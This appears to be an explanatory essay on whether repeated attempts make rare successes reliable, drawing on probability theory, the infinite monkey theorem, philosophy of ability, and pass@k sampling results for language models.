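# Whether Repeated Attempts Make Chance Discoveries Reliable, and What Rare Breakthroughs Do for a Search

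## The argument from repeated attempts

The argument from repetition holds that if an event has any chance above zero of happening on one attempt, and the attempts can go on without limit, then the event is practically certain to happen eventually. Writers have applied the argument to monkeys at typewriters, the origin of life, and more recently scientific discovery by AI systems, which their operators can copy and rerun at will. The standard answer, called the reply from limits, is that every real search runs out of money and time, so the result of endless attempts tells us little about what a limited number will achieve. An attempt is one run of a search process that either succeeds or fails at its target. The chance per attempt, p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

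Both positions appear in an online exchange about Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), an essay on why large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had not yet produced a genuine breakthrough. Tens of millions of people had seriously used the models by then, and Gwern thought at least a few examples should have surfaced. Gwern's tentative explanation was that the models don't learn from experience or keep thinking between tasks. Gwern proposed a background search through random pairs of ideas, which would be expensive because so few pairs would yield anything.

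A reader who shared the essay on a discussion forum on 21 July 2025 qualified it, writing that language models had already produced insights and so could not be incapable of insight in principle, but that they lacked the practical ability to produce it with any regularity. As evidence, the reader offered a small mathematical result and an anecdote from chemistry. In the anecdote, a model had solved a step in the synthesis of a compound and given a plausible account of why the step worked, and an internet search had turned up no earlier discussion of it.

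Another participant thought both examples were weak. In their view, the mathematicians could have filled in their step themselves with standard techniques. The single chemistry case looked like luck to them, because models suggest many ideas and people may report only the ones that work. They would have found a long list of such cases convincing.

The reader who had shared the essay replied that one example was enough to support the claim, because if a model has produced an insight, even by luck, then a model can produce an insight. The reader granted that luck would be very bad news in practice, since repeating the insight by pure chance would take a long time. They also said they were not suggesting that current designs would go from a few insights to enough to replace AI researchers. They argued that debates about what AI can never do are seldom productive, since a machine with arbitrary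 resources can solve any problem trivially, and that it is better to ask what a given approach can do with limited resources. The reader preferred to ask whether any method could get a language model to generate and recognise scientific insights on its own, at least as fast as human scientists do, and in 2025 both sides could agree that no method had done so.

The factual half of this dispute quickly became outdated. *Q* (2026), an August note on the pace of discovery from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes many discoveries by language models whose prompts were apparently generic and contained no expertise about the particular problem. These cases show that the chance is above zero for some discoveries, so an anecdote about chemistry is no longer needed to show it. Generic prompts also allow more attempts, because they can be sent again without an expert's help. If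 an expert had to give the model hints before each attempt, the expert's time would limit how often anyone could try.

### Four premises

The claim that one example shows possibility is modest. The argument from repetition goes further, from possibility to near-certainty, and it needs four premises to get there:

1. The chance per attempt is above zero.
2. The system can run again, and each new attempt has a fresh and equal chance of success.
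3. Someone or something will recognise a success when it comes.
4. The number of attempts has no limit.

If all four premises hold, a searcher who keeps going will, with probability one, eventually reach a recognised success. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

"Fresh" in the second premise means independent. Attempts are independent if, once p is known, the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Rolls of a die are independent, but runs of a computer program that starts from the same random numbers every time are not. If the first run fails, every later run under otherwise identical conditions will fail in the same way. For this argument, a system is reproducible if its operator can run it again under the same conditions with new random choices.

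### The arithmetic

An attempt that succeeds with chance p fails with chance 1 − p. For independent attempts, the chance that the first N all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. Everything else is a case with at least one success, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For any p above zero, (1 − p)^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the chance of success climbs towards one.

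Let W be the mean number of attempts up to and including the first success. The searcher always makes one attempt. If it fails, as it does with chance 1 − p, the searcher is back where they began and needs another W attempts on average. Hence W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success reaches 95 percent when (1 − p)^N falls to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−pN), which equals 0.05 when pN is about 3.0. The searcher therefore needs about 3/p attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, and about 4.6/p for 99 percent.

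For a chance per attempt of one in a million, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The mean wait here is a million attempts, but a searcher who makes a million attempts still has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing. Half of all searchers would succeed within the first 693,000 attempts, and the mean is higher because a minority wait much longer. After a million failures, the expected further wait is still a million attempts, so a searcher who feels that a success is due is committing the gambler's fallacy.

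For small p, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product pN, so a target ten times less likely takes about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. When pN is much less than 1, the chance is approximately pN, so a thousand attempts at a one-in-a-million target give about one chance in a thousand.

These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the chance is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. Even if the attempts never stop, the chance that all of them fail is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which converges to one half. A search that tries its most promising ideas first might behave this way. The argument therefore needs more than a positive chance on each attempt. It is enough if the chance never drops below some fixed positive minimum, however low.

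### The reply from limits

According to the reply from limits, this algebra is correct, but the number of attempts is limited. For any p above zero, some number of attempts will raise the chance of success to 95 percent, but no single number will do so for every p. Whatever number of attempts N a searcher can make, there are targets with a chance per attempt a thousand times smaller than 1/N, and the searcher's overall chance of hitting such a target is about 0.1 percent. As the number of attempts grows without limit, success becomes nearly certain whether the chance per attempt is one in ten or one in a trillion trillion, so the limit doesn't help anyone decide whether to begin.

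The biologist George Wald's August 1954 essay on the origin of life in *Scientific American* shows how easily the two settings are confused. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, Wald puts the available time at around two billion years. He argues that, however improbable life's spontaneous origin may seem, it will almost certainly happen at least once in that time, and writes that "time itself performs the miracles". Two billion years is very long, but it is finite. Suppose nature makes one attempt a year. If the chance each year is one in a billion, the probability that life appears within the period is 86 percent. If the chance is one in a trillion, the probability is 0.2 percent. Wald's conclusion may well be true, but it depends on how improbable the event is, which he asks readers to set aside.

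The participant who called the chemistry result lucky and the one who defended it disagreed less than they seemed to. The defender's argument needed only a chance of success above zero, while the critic wanted evidence of how large that chance was. A single success, picked from an unknown number of failures, is good evidence that the chance is above zero but very poor evidence of its size.

### The infinite monkey theorem

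The best-known mathematical form of the argument is the infinite monkey theorem. In it, a monkey presses keys forever on a keyboard with a finite number of keys. Every key is equally likely at each press, and every press is independent of the rest. Any finite text chosen in advance will then almost surely appear in the output infinitely many times.

The proof uses only the formula for N attempts. Suppose the text is "banana", the keyboard has 50 keys, and each consecutive block of six characters the monkey types counts as one attempt. The chance that a block reads "banana" is (1/50)^6, or one in 15,625,000,000, so the chance that none of the first N blocks matches is (1 − 1/15,625,000,000)^N. This is about 0.9999 after a million blocks, 0.53 after ten billion and 0.0017 after a hundred billion, and it keeps falling towards zero. A longer text makes p smaller but not zero, so the same proof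 covers *Hamlet*, although the wait for *Hamlet* would be far longer than the physical universe allows.

The calculation is the same whether one monkey types N blocks in a row or N monkeys type one block each, provided they type independently. More copies can therefore substitute for more time. This is much of the argument's appeal for software, since an operator with enough computers can run a million attempts at once.

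"Almost surely" is a technical term meaning "with probability one", which still leaves failure logically possible. The monkey could press G at every press forever. The probability of that endless row of Gs is zero, but so is the probability of every other particular endless sequence, including the one the monkey actually types. The theorem also gives no date by which "banana" must have appeared, because the chance that it is still missing remains above zero after any finite number of blocks.

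*Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys* (2025), a mathematical paper on the theorem, presents it as an elementary fact that anything possible is bound to occur eventually in repeated trials. This is correct if the trials are independent and the chance is the same in each, but the series of shrinking chances above shows that it can fail without this condition. The paper then quotes the French mathematician Émile Borel to emphasise the point, though Borel's own purpose was nearly the opposite.

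The typing monkeys now illustrate eventual certainty, but they were first used to illustrate the reply from limits. They entered probability theory in an article on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the behaviour of heat and gases by the random motion of molecules. Borel (1913), in *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité*, imagined a million monkeys typing at random for ten hours a day and producing, within a year, exact copies of all the books in the world's richest libraries. He chose an event that his readers would dismiss as too improbable, then told them that a visible breach of the laws of statistical mechanics was less probable still. In 1928 the physicist Arthur Eddington similarly compared an army of monkeys writing all the books in the British Museum with the molecules of a gas gathering by chance in one half of their vessel. Both men treated a sufficiently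 small chance as equivalent to none.

The theorem is mathematically beyond dispute, but it assumes three of the four premises. Every text has a chance above zero because the keys are equally likely. Each block is a fresh attempt with the same chance as the last because the presses are independent, and the number of blocks has no limit because the monkey is immortal. The fourth premise, recognition, never arises, because the theorem concerns only whether the text occurs and somebody has already written the text down. A searcher who wants an unknown proof or an unknown drug has no copy to compare against. Jorge Luis Borges saw the difficulty in a 1939 essay about a library of everything the monkeys could produce, in which each sensible line would lie among millions of lines of gibberish and generations of readers might pass along the shelves without finding one tolerable page.

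Real typists may not meet the stipulated conditions either. In 2002, lecturers and students from the University of Plymouth left a computer keyboard with six macaques at Paignton Zoo in Devon from 1 May to 22 June. The monkeys produced five pages, mostly of the letter S, and the lead male hit the keyboard with a stone. Mike Phillips, who directed the university's institute of digital arts, concluded that monkeys are not random generators. He said they had noticed that pressing a key made something happen on the screen and were interested in that.

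## When a lucky success counts as an ability

A search can be very likely to succeed even if almost every attempt fails. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and a searcher makes three million attempts, anyone who knows the odds will predict a success, although the attempt that works will be a fluke. Whether that searcher is lucky or able depends partly on what "chance discovery" means, because people use the phrase in two ways.

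### Hitting a target and finding something else

Charles Goodyear spent years trying to make rubber that would not melt in summer heat. By the usual account, he found the answer in 1839, when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson wanted to use a radio antenna in New Jersey for astronomy but could not get rid of a faint hiss. The hiss, which remained after they cleaned pigeon droppings out of the antenna, was radiation left over from the early universe.

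Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of January 1754 to describe discovering, "by accidents and sagacity", things one was not looking for. Penzias and Wilson's discovery fits that definition, but Goodyear's doesn't, because he found what he wanted by a route he hadn't planned. The chemist Royston Roberts, in a 1989 book on accidental discoveries, called cases like Goodyear's pseudoserendipity. In 2018 Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy, added cases in which the researcher had no particular target, including some where the finding solved a problem that arose only later.

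One searcher can find by accident what another is looking for. Penzias and Wilson were cleaning their antenna to remove noise that turned out to be the cosmic microwave background, while a group at Princeton was building an instrument to detect that radiation.

The argument from repetition applies to targets set in advance, since it uses the chance that an attempt will produce a particular event. When nobody has named the event, the relevant chance is that of finding anything worth noticing, which can be much larger. Suppose an experiment could turn up any of a thousand surprises, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of at least one surprise is then about one in a thousand, but someone looking back at the surprise that occurred will be tempted to quote the chance of that particular one, which is one in a million.

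An example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. Given a pack of cards, Kenny can pick out on request a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick out a red card on request, or a black one. Similarly, a laboratory might reliably find something surprising but be very bad at finding any particular thing that an outsider names. Gwern's proposed search through random pairs of ideas would need only the ability to find something surprising.

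### The darts player and the safe

Kenny also imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't do it again. He concluded that the player lacked the ability, so doing something once does not prove the ability to do it. The forum reader relied on the principle Kenny rejected when arguing that a model can produce an insight if it has produced one once, even by luck.

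Philosophers still disagree about that principle. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends it for particular occasions. Suppose Susie, a small child, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If someone asks for the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm, the natural answer is 0.1 percent. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, because she lacks control. Mandelkern accepts that one hit doesn't show a general ability to hit bullseyes, and he thinks everyone will agree. The dispute doesn't affect a bet on the 3 pm throw, since the chance of a hit is 0.1 percent either way.

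*Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) describes a harder case. Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know that its code is 448-961-5237. She can dial those digits, and dialling them would open the safe, yet most people would say that she can't open it. Similarly, Pruss (2010) notes that he could press buttons and move levers in a sequence that would fly a plane, though he can't fly one.

Schwarz distinguishes two readings of "can". Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because something within her power amounts to opening it. She can open it "transparently" only if, roughly, she can make a decision that would give her good reason to believe the safe will open. Similarly, he holds that a poor darts player can hit the bullseye effectively but not transparently.

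If Maisy's safe had a three-digit code, she could try every code from 000 to 999 in less than three hours, at ten seconds a code. If she had a free afternoon and decided to do this, she would have excellent reason to believe that the safe would open. By Schwarz's test, she could therefore open it transparently by evening, though not on her first try. With the original ten-digit code, the same method would take up to 317 years, even at one code a second.

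We are more reluctant to say the same of Susie, the darts player, even though she can also keep trying. One reason is that Maisy never has to repeat a failed code, so she is certain to succeed by her thousandth try. Susie's chance of at least one bullseye is 63 percent after a thousand throws, and it never quite reaches 100. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because after ten thousand throws her chance is 99.995 percent, and few human abilities are that dependable.

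The bigger reason is how people count failures. In a game of darts, every miss sets the player back, and earlier throws don't help with the next one. Once Maisy has opened the safe, nobody minds how many wrong codes she dialled, and the safe stays open. If someone offered Susie a prize for hitting a single bullseye by nightfall, she would probably win it. About 3,000 throws would give her a 95 percent chance, and at ten seconds each they would take a little over eight hours. Searching for a mathematical proof is like opening the safe or trying for the prize, because one success is enough and a failed attempt usually wastes only time and money.

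Some tasks don't allow repeated attempts. Schwarz imagines a woman in a room with three doors, one of them unlocked. If she tries a locked door, the unlocked one locks too. He says she can leave, but only by luck. Her one-in-three chance is far better than Susie's on any throw, but she can't improve it by trying again.

### One attempt or the whole search

Process reliabilism, a theory in epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge) that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is based mainly on the difference between luck and reliability. Under this theory, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Goldman counts wishful thinking and guesswork among the unreliable processes, and ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning among the reliable ones.

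Goldman's standard concerns only the beliefs that a process produces, but a searcher also needs the process to find its target. Imagine a program that picks numbers at random, tests whether each one divides some very large number, and reports only those that do. Any report it makes is true, so the program is perfectly reliable in Goldman's sense, even if it runs for a year and reports nothing. Goldman later called a process's capacity to produce many true beliefs its "power". For a search, the corresponding measure is how often it finds its target.

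Both measures depend on how one describes the process. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, and only a type of process can have a success rate. The process behind her belief belongs to many types, such as vision, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). These types differ widely in reliability, so reliabilism cannot be applied to Smith's belief until someone picks the relevant one, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

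Conee and Feldman require any solution to follow a principle, to fit defensible judgements about which beliefs are justified, and not to rely on those judgements under another name. They compare the phrase "the relevant type" with the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, which is uninformative if one decides which type is suitable after seeing which horse won. They judge the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak".

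Weatherson, in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, adds a difficulty that applies directly to searches. Before asking what type a process belongs to, we have to decide which stretch of activity was the process, and that question too has more than one possible answer. Suppose each attempt in a search has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The same success can come from a single attempt, which fails 99.99 percent of the time, and from a run of 30,000 attempts, which succeeds at least once 95 percent of the time.

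The two figures don't conflict, since one is the success rate of a single attempt and the other is the success rate of a run of 30,000. They may still seem to let us call any search reliable by including enough attempts in its description. A reliabilist has to choose one description because they must reach a single verdict on Smith's belief. Someone planning a search doesn't have to reach such a verdict, and can use the success rate for the number of attempts they will make, which they know or can decide. If they can make only 100 attempts, their chance of success is about 1 percent, however they describe the search.

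The choice is legitimate only if it is made before the result. Suppose a searcher succeeds on attempt 212, stops, and then describes the process as "the search that ended in a proof". Every search of that type succeeds, but only because the description includes the success. This is the same mistake as the one about the horses. An honest description would give the number of attempts the searcher was prepared to make, which may have been 212 or 50,000.

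Fixing the number of attempts settles only part of the generality problem. The searcher must still decide which past attempts are similar enough to use in estimating the chance of success per attempt. An estimate based on "problems in combinatorics" may be very different from one based on "problems in combinatorics that experts have worked on for forty years". This uncertainty is about the evidence and doesn't leave anyone free to choose the answer they like.

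### When a machine-learning model has a capability

Researchers who evaluate AI systems face the same question when they say what a model can do. Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a capability requires reliable success. Their example is an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with equal chances. UNIFORM could by chance produce any text that a real language model produces, but Harding and Sharadin think that very few claims about its abilities are true.

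Their own proposal is that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model tries, in their thin sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. One way to check is to alter the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything will fail the first check, so its correct answer is a coincidence.

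Suppose a model is given the same conjecture 10,000 times and proves it once. Suppose also that its failures are real attempts, which change when the conjecture changes and stay on topic when someone rewords it. The model tries every time and almost always fails, so by Harding and Sharadin's standard it lacks the ability to prove that conjecture. They would also want it to succeed across a range of problems before crediting it with a general ability to prove things.

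But the operator could add a short program that runs the model 50,000 times, sends each output to a proof checker and returns the first correct proof. If the attempts are independent, this arrangement succeeds 99 percent of the time. Harding and Sharadin count the method of sampling a model's outputs as a background condition, and their definition needs only one set of conditions under which the model is reliable. On that reading, the model can prove the conjecture. They also say that when the machinery around a model becomes especially complex, it is better to regard the whole as a new model, in which case only the combination has the ability. They consider such boundaries largely a matter of convention, and here the convention determines whether the model itself can prove the conjecture.

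Suppose UNIFORM draws at random from 50,000 tokens, one of which is "57". Given 150,000 draws and a checker that already has the right answer, it will "add" 23 and 34 with a 95 percent chance of success. The checker has done the addition, so it would be absurd to credit UNIFORM. A proof checker is different, because it can recognise a correct proof without already having one. But UNIFORM's chance of producing a particular proof of 1,000 tokens is about one in 10^4,699 per attempt, so even a perfect checker would be no help in practice. The model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has already done nearly all of the narrowing that the search requires.

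*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning in language models, defines capability by a model's probability of success on a task within a limit on computation. If that probability is below a tiny threshold, the paper treats success as statistically impossible. If it is above a much higher threshold, the model has a stable capability, which the paper contrasts with "lucky guesses". On tasks between the two thresholds, results vary greatly from run to run. A task that a model solves once in 10,000 single attempts would fall below any ordinary threshold for reliability, but it could pass such a threshold if the model had a budget of 50,000 attempts and a checker to identify correct answers.

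Others emphasize consistency across tasks. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a regular pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, so no single success establishes one. A single failure doesn't show that a capability is missing either, since it may come from an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer. The definition makes sense for a user who wants a model to handle thousands of routine requests, but it is less useful to someone who wants a proof of one conjecture and doesn't need the model to prove anything else.

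### Reliability at a budget

For a search, then, a claim of reliability should name the target, the budget and the chance of success that counts as good enough:

**A system finds X reliably at budget B if its chance of finding X at least once within B exceeds a stated level.**

The system includes everything that the budget pays for, including any checker, so nobody has to decide where the model ends. With a level of 95 percent, the examples compare as follows:

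| Search | Chance on the first attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three doors, one try allowed | 1 in 3 | Out of reach |
| Three-digit safe, codes in order | 1 in 1,000 | 950 |
| Susie's darts | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Model with a proof checker | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Ten-digit safe, codes in order | 1 in 10 billion | 9.5 billion |
| UNIFORM, one particular 1,000-token proof | 1 in 10^4,699 | About 3 × 10^4,699 |

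The level depends on the consequences of a success or a failure. Harding and Sharadin observe that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. Someone guarding against a dangerous result might therefore set the level at 1 percent, which the model in the table reaches after about 100 attempts, while someone who has promised a customer a proof might want 99 percent, which takes about 46,000.

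Under this definition, a success is lucky if it was unlikely to occur within the budget the searcher had set. The chemistry anecdote from the forum is hard to classify because the budget would have to include every conversation that might have produced a similar story, and nobody on the forum knew how many there had been.

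## Whether the chance per attempt is above zero, and how small it is

The first premise of the argument from repetition is that each attempt has some chance of success, and for a language model this is nearly always true. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random. These probabilities are usually all above zero, so any text that fits within the model's output limit has some chance of appearing. Some operators, however, discard the least likely tokens before each draw, and a text that needs one of those tokens then has no chance. But the premise also holds for UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks every token blindly, whose chance of writing a particular proof is one in 10^4,699. A searcher therefore also needs to know how small the chance is and whether it changes from one attempt to the next.

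### Chances that shrink

In the earlier example of shrinking chances, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance on attempt n is 1/(n + 1)². The chance of failing on attempt n is then n(n + 2)/(n + 1)², and the chance that all attempts fail is

(1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × (3 × 5)/(4 × 4) × …

Almost every factor cancels, so the chance that all N attempts fail is (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. The searcher's chance of at least one success therefore always stays below 50 percent. It is 25 percent after one attempt, 45 percent after ten and 49.5 percent after a hundred.

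If the chance of success on attempt n is 1/(n + 1), the chances run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance that the first N attempts all fail is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1), which equals 1/(N + 1) and falls to zero as N grows. Success is certain in the limit, but it can take a very long time. Reaching a 95 percent chance of success takes 19 attempts, 99 percent takes 99, and 99.9 percent takes 999. The mean wait is the sum, from N = 0 upward, of the chance that the first N attempts all fail, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. This sum is infinite, even though half of all searches succeed on the first attempt, because a few searches last so long.

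Two results from probability theory, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, explain the difference. They carry the names of Émile Borel, who introduced the typing monkeys, and the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli. Both concern an endless series of events, each with its own chance:

- **First lemma.** If the chances add up to a finite total, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. The events need not be independent.
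- **Second lemma.** If the chances add up to infinity and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen.

In a search for one success, the chance that a series of independent attempts all fail is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of their chances of success, because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p). If S grows without limit as attempts continue, the chance that they all fail falls to zero. If S stays finite and no single attempt is sure to succeed, some chance of endless failure remains. For example, the chances 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 0.645, while 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity. When every attempt has the same chance p, the sum after N attempts is pN, which is why that product mattered in the simple case.

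A finite sum also limits the chance that the rest of a search will succeed. In the example with squares, the chances of all attempts after the hundredth add up to less than 0.01, so a searcher who has failed a hundred times has less than a 1 percent chance of ever succeeding, even with endless further attempts.

This can happen when easy ideas run out. Suppose a mathematician tries her most promising idea first, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and each later idea is 1 percent less likely to work than the one before. The chances add up to only 0.1, so her chance of ever finding a proof is about 9.5 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the first 300 ideas. Suppose instead that the chance stops falling at 1 in 100,000. She will then succeed eventually with probability one, although she will probably need tens of thousands of ideas. The first 300 ideas have the same chances of working in both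 cases, so she can't tell from their results which case she is in.

An operator who repeatedly sends a model the same prompt avoids this decline, because every run draws from the same distribution. If the operator changes the prompt each time, or shows the model its earlier failures, the chance may fall as good ideas run out. It may also rise, as it did for Maisy when she crossed off each wrong code for the safe.

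### What a run of failures reveals

A searcher rarely knows p in advance, but can estimate it with the rule of succession, which comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of success on the next attempt is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After n straight failures, the estimate is 1/(n + 2). The rule follows if the searcher starts out thinking every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and then gives less weight to high values as failures accumulate.

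For a searcher who keeps failing, the estimates run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This is the series in which success is eventually certain but the mean wait is infinite. Here, though, p stays the same and only the searcher's estimate of it falls. Under the same rule, after n straight failures, the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts is n/(2n + 1), which is just under a half when n is large.

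Another rule needs no assumption about which values of p are likely. After n straight failures, statisticians conclude with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n, because if p were that high or higher, n straight failures would occur no more than about 5 percent of the time. The limit is about 3 percent after 100 failures and 0.03 percent after 10,000. The same arithmetic gave the earlier result that a 95 percent chance of success takes about 3/p attempts. The rule gives only an upper limit, since no number of failures can show that p is above zero.

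Laplace's rule treats all values of p as equally likely, so it gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. This is a weakness, because there is often good reason to take that possibility seriously. For instance, a conjecture may be false, in which case no attempt to prove it can succeed.

Suppose a searcher starts by giving a probability of 10 percent to p = 0 and spreads the other 90 percent evenly over the values from 0 to 1. An impossible task is certain to produce 100 failures in a row, while a task with an unknown chance, spread evenly, does so with probability 1/101. After 100 failures, the probability that the task is impossible is

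0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/101) = 92 percent.

For one searcher, the chance that endless attempts would ever succeed has dropped from 90 percent to 8 percent, but for another, who uses Laplace's rule, it is still 100 percent. The chance of a success in the next 100 attempts is about 4 percent for the first searcher and almost 50 percent for the second.

The figure of 92 percent depends heavily on the even spread, which makes very small positive values of p improbable from the start. A searcher might instead think p is either 0, one in a million or one in ten, and give each a probability of one third. A hundred failures would practically rule out one in ten but leave the other two about equally likely. It would take millions of attempts to tell them apart. Someone who can make only a few thousand attempts has little reason to care which is true, because even if p is one in a million, they have less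 than a 1 percent chance of success.

### Whether inventions have a constant chance

These inferences assume that p stays the same during the search. Tom Davidson made a similar assumption in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, on when someone might build AI with general human-level abilities. He treated the history of the field as a series of failed trials, such as calendar years. He found severe problems with applying Laplace's rule to these trials. For example, it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. He replaced it with a family of rules that includes Laplace's as a special case. If a forecaster starts from a chance of 1 in 100 and otherwise follows Laplace, the estimate after 65 failed years is 1 in 165, compared with 1 in 67 under the original rule.

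Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains Davidson's report in the illustrated guide *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). The guide led to an argument on a forum, where one reader thought that a constant chance per trial made no sense for an invention, because it implies that a failed attempt brings the field no closer to success. The reader thought that the earliest attempts at any invention had essentially no chance of complete success, and that later attempts had little more until people understood enough of what the invention required, when it became almost inevitable.

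Another reader disagreed, citing Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as filaments for his light bulb. The reader argued that Edison never reached a level of understanding that let him predict which would work. He would have succeeded earlier if he had tried carbonised cotton thread earlier, so each new material was much like another lottery ticket. The critic answered that work on the light bulb began long before Edison. Inventors in ancient Greece couldn't have made one in hundreds of years of trying, but by the late nineteenth century there were dozens of working designs, and the first patent was about forty years old.

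The two readers were describing different periods. While Edison was testing filaments, his equipment and knowledge changed little, so it is reasonable to assume a roughly constant chance of success for each material. Over the preceding centuries, the chance rose from zero because people learned about electricity and obtained better materials. The critic accepted that a constant chance could work as a model over short periods.

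The 3/n rule therefore applies only to attempts made under the same conditions as the next one. We could have learned nothing about Edison's chances from a thousand Greek failures, and a thousand failures by an old AI model do not set an upper bound on its successor's chance of success.

### Many problems at once

People who test AI systems usually give them many problems and measure coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems a system solves at least once in k attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of faults reported in real software, a now-outdated model fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43 percent.

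If every fault had had the same 15.9 percent chance, the model would have fixed 99 percent of them within 27 attempts. Instead it still had 44 percent left after 250, so the chance per attempt must have varied enormously from fault to fault. Let f(p) describe how common each value of p is among the problems. Then

share unsolved after k attempts = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

and coverage is 1 minus this share. For any single problem, the chance of being unsolved falls exponentially: about 0.69/p further attempts cut it in half, however many have gone before. The average falls more slowly, because the easy problems soon drop out and leave the hard ones behind.

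Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this using results from Pythia, a family of small models, on 128 mathematics problems. Failure on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law, with the share unsolved roughly proportional to k^(−b). (Strictly, the law is for the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the share unsolved when that share is small.) They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if f(p) is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero.

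The power law follows from such a distribution because, when k is large, only small values of p still matter, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp turns the integral of e^(−kp) p^(b−1) into k^(−b) times a constant. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a small group of very hard problems comes to dominate the average.

With an exponent of 0.3, there are about half as many problems each time p falls by a factor of ten. For example, half the problems in a test might have a chance of 10 percent, a quarter a chance of 1 percent, an eighth a chance of 0.1 percent, and so on. The table gives the share still unsolved in the first three groups and in the whole test.

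| Attempts per problem | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 0.005% | 8% |

Within each group, failures vanish quickly once the number of attempts passes 1/p. For the test as a whole, the exponent is 0.3, so each halving of the failures takes about ten times as many attempts (2^(1/0.3) is about 10). Going from 8 percent unsolved to 1 percent takes three more halvings, or about ten million attempts per problem. With an exponent of 0.5, each halving would take four times as many attempts, and with an exponent of 1, twice as many.

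If all values of p are equally common, the integral is exactly 1/(k + 1). This is also the chance of k straight failures for a searcher who follows Laplace's rule, because the same integral applies to one problem of unknown difficulty, with f(p) describing the searcher's beliefs about p. If 20 percent of the problems are impossible for a system (p = 0), its coverage will level off at 80 percent. If no problem has a chance below some positive minimum, the integral eventually falls exponentially instead of following a power law.

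### Forecasts from a small number of attempts

Because attempts cost money, researchers would like to make a few and extrapolate. They usually fit a power law to the early results, and Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain how this can fail. Suppose the share of problems unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. The first term is much larger during the first ten attempts, and extrapolating from it alone gives 0.09 percent unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.59 percent, because by then the second term, which shrinks more slowly, accounts for most of the failures.

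Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each problem. They also give the hardest problems a larger share of the attempts. Their forecasts were much more accurate than those of the older methods when checked against 10,000 actual attempts per problem. But their method assumes that every problem has a fixed chance above zero, so it can't show that some problems are impossible.

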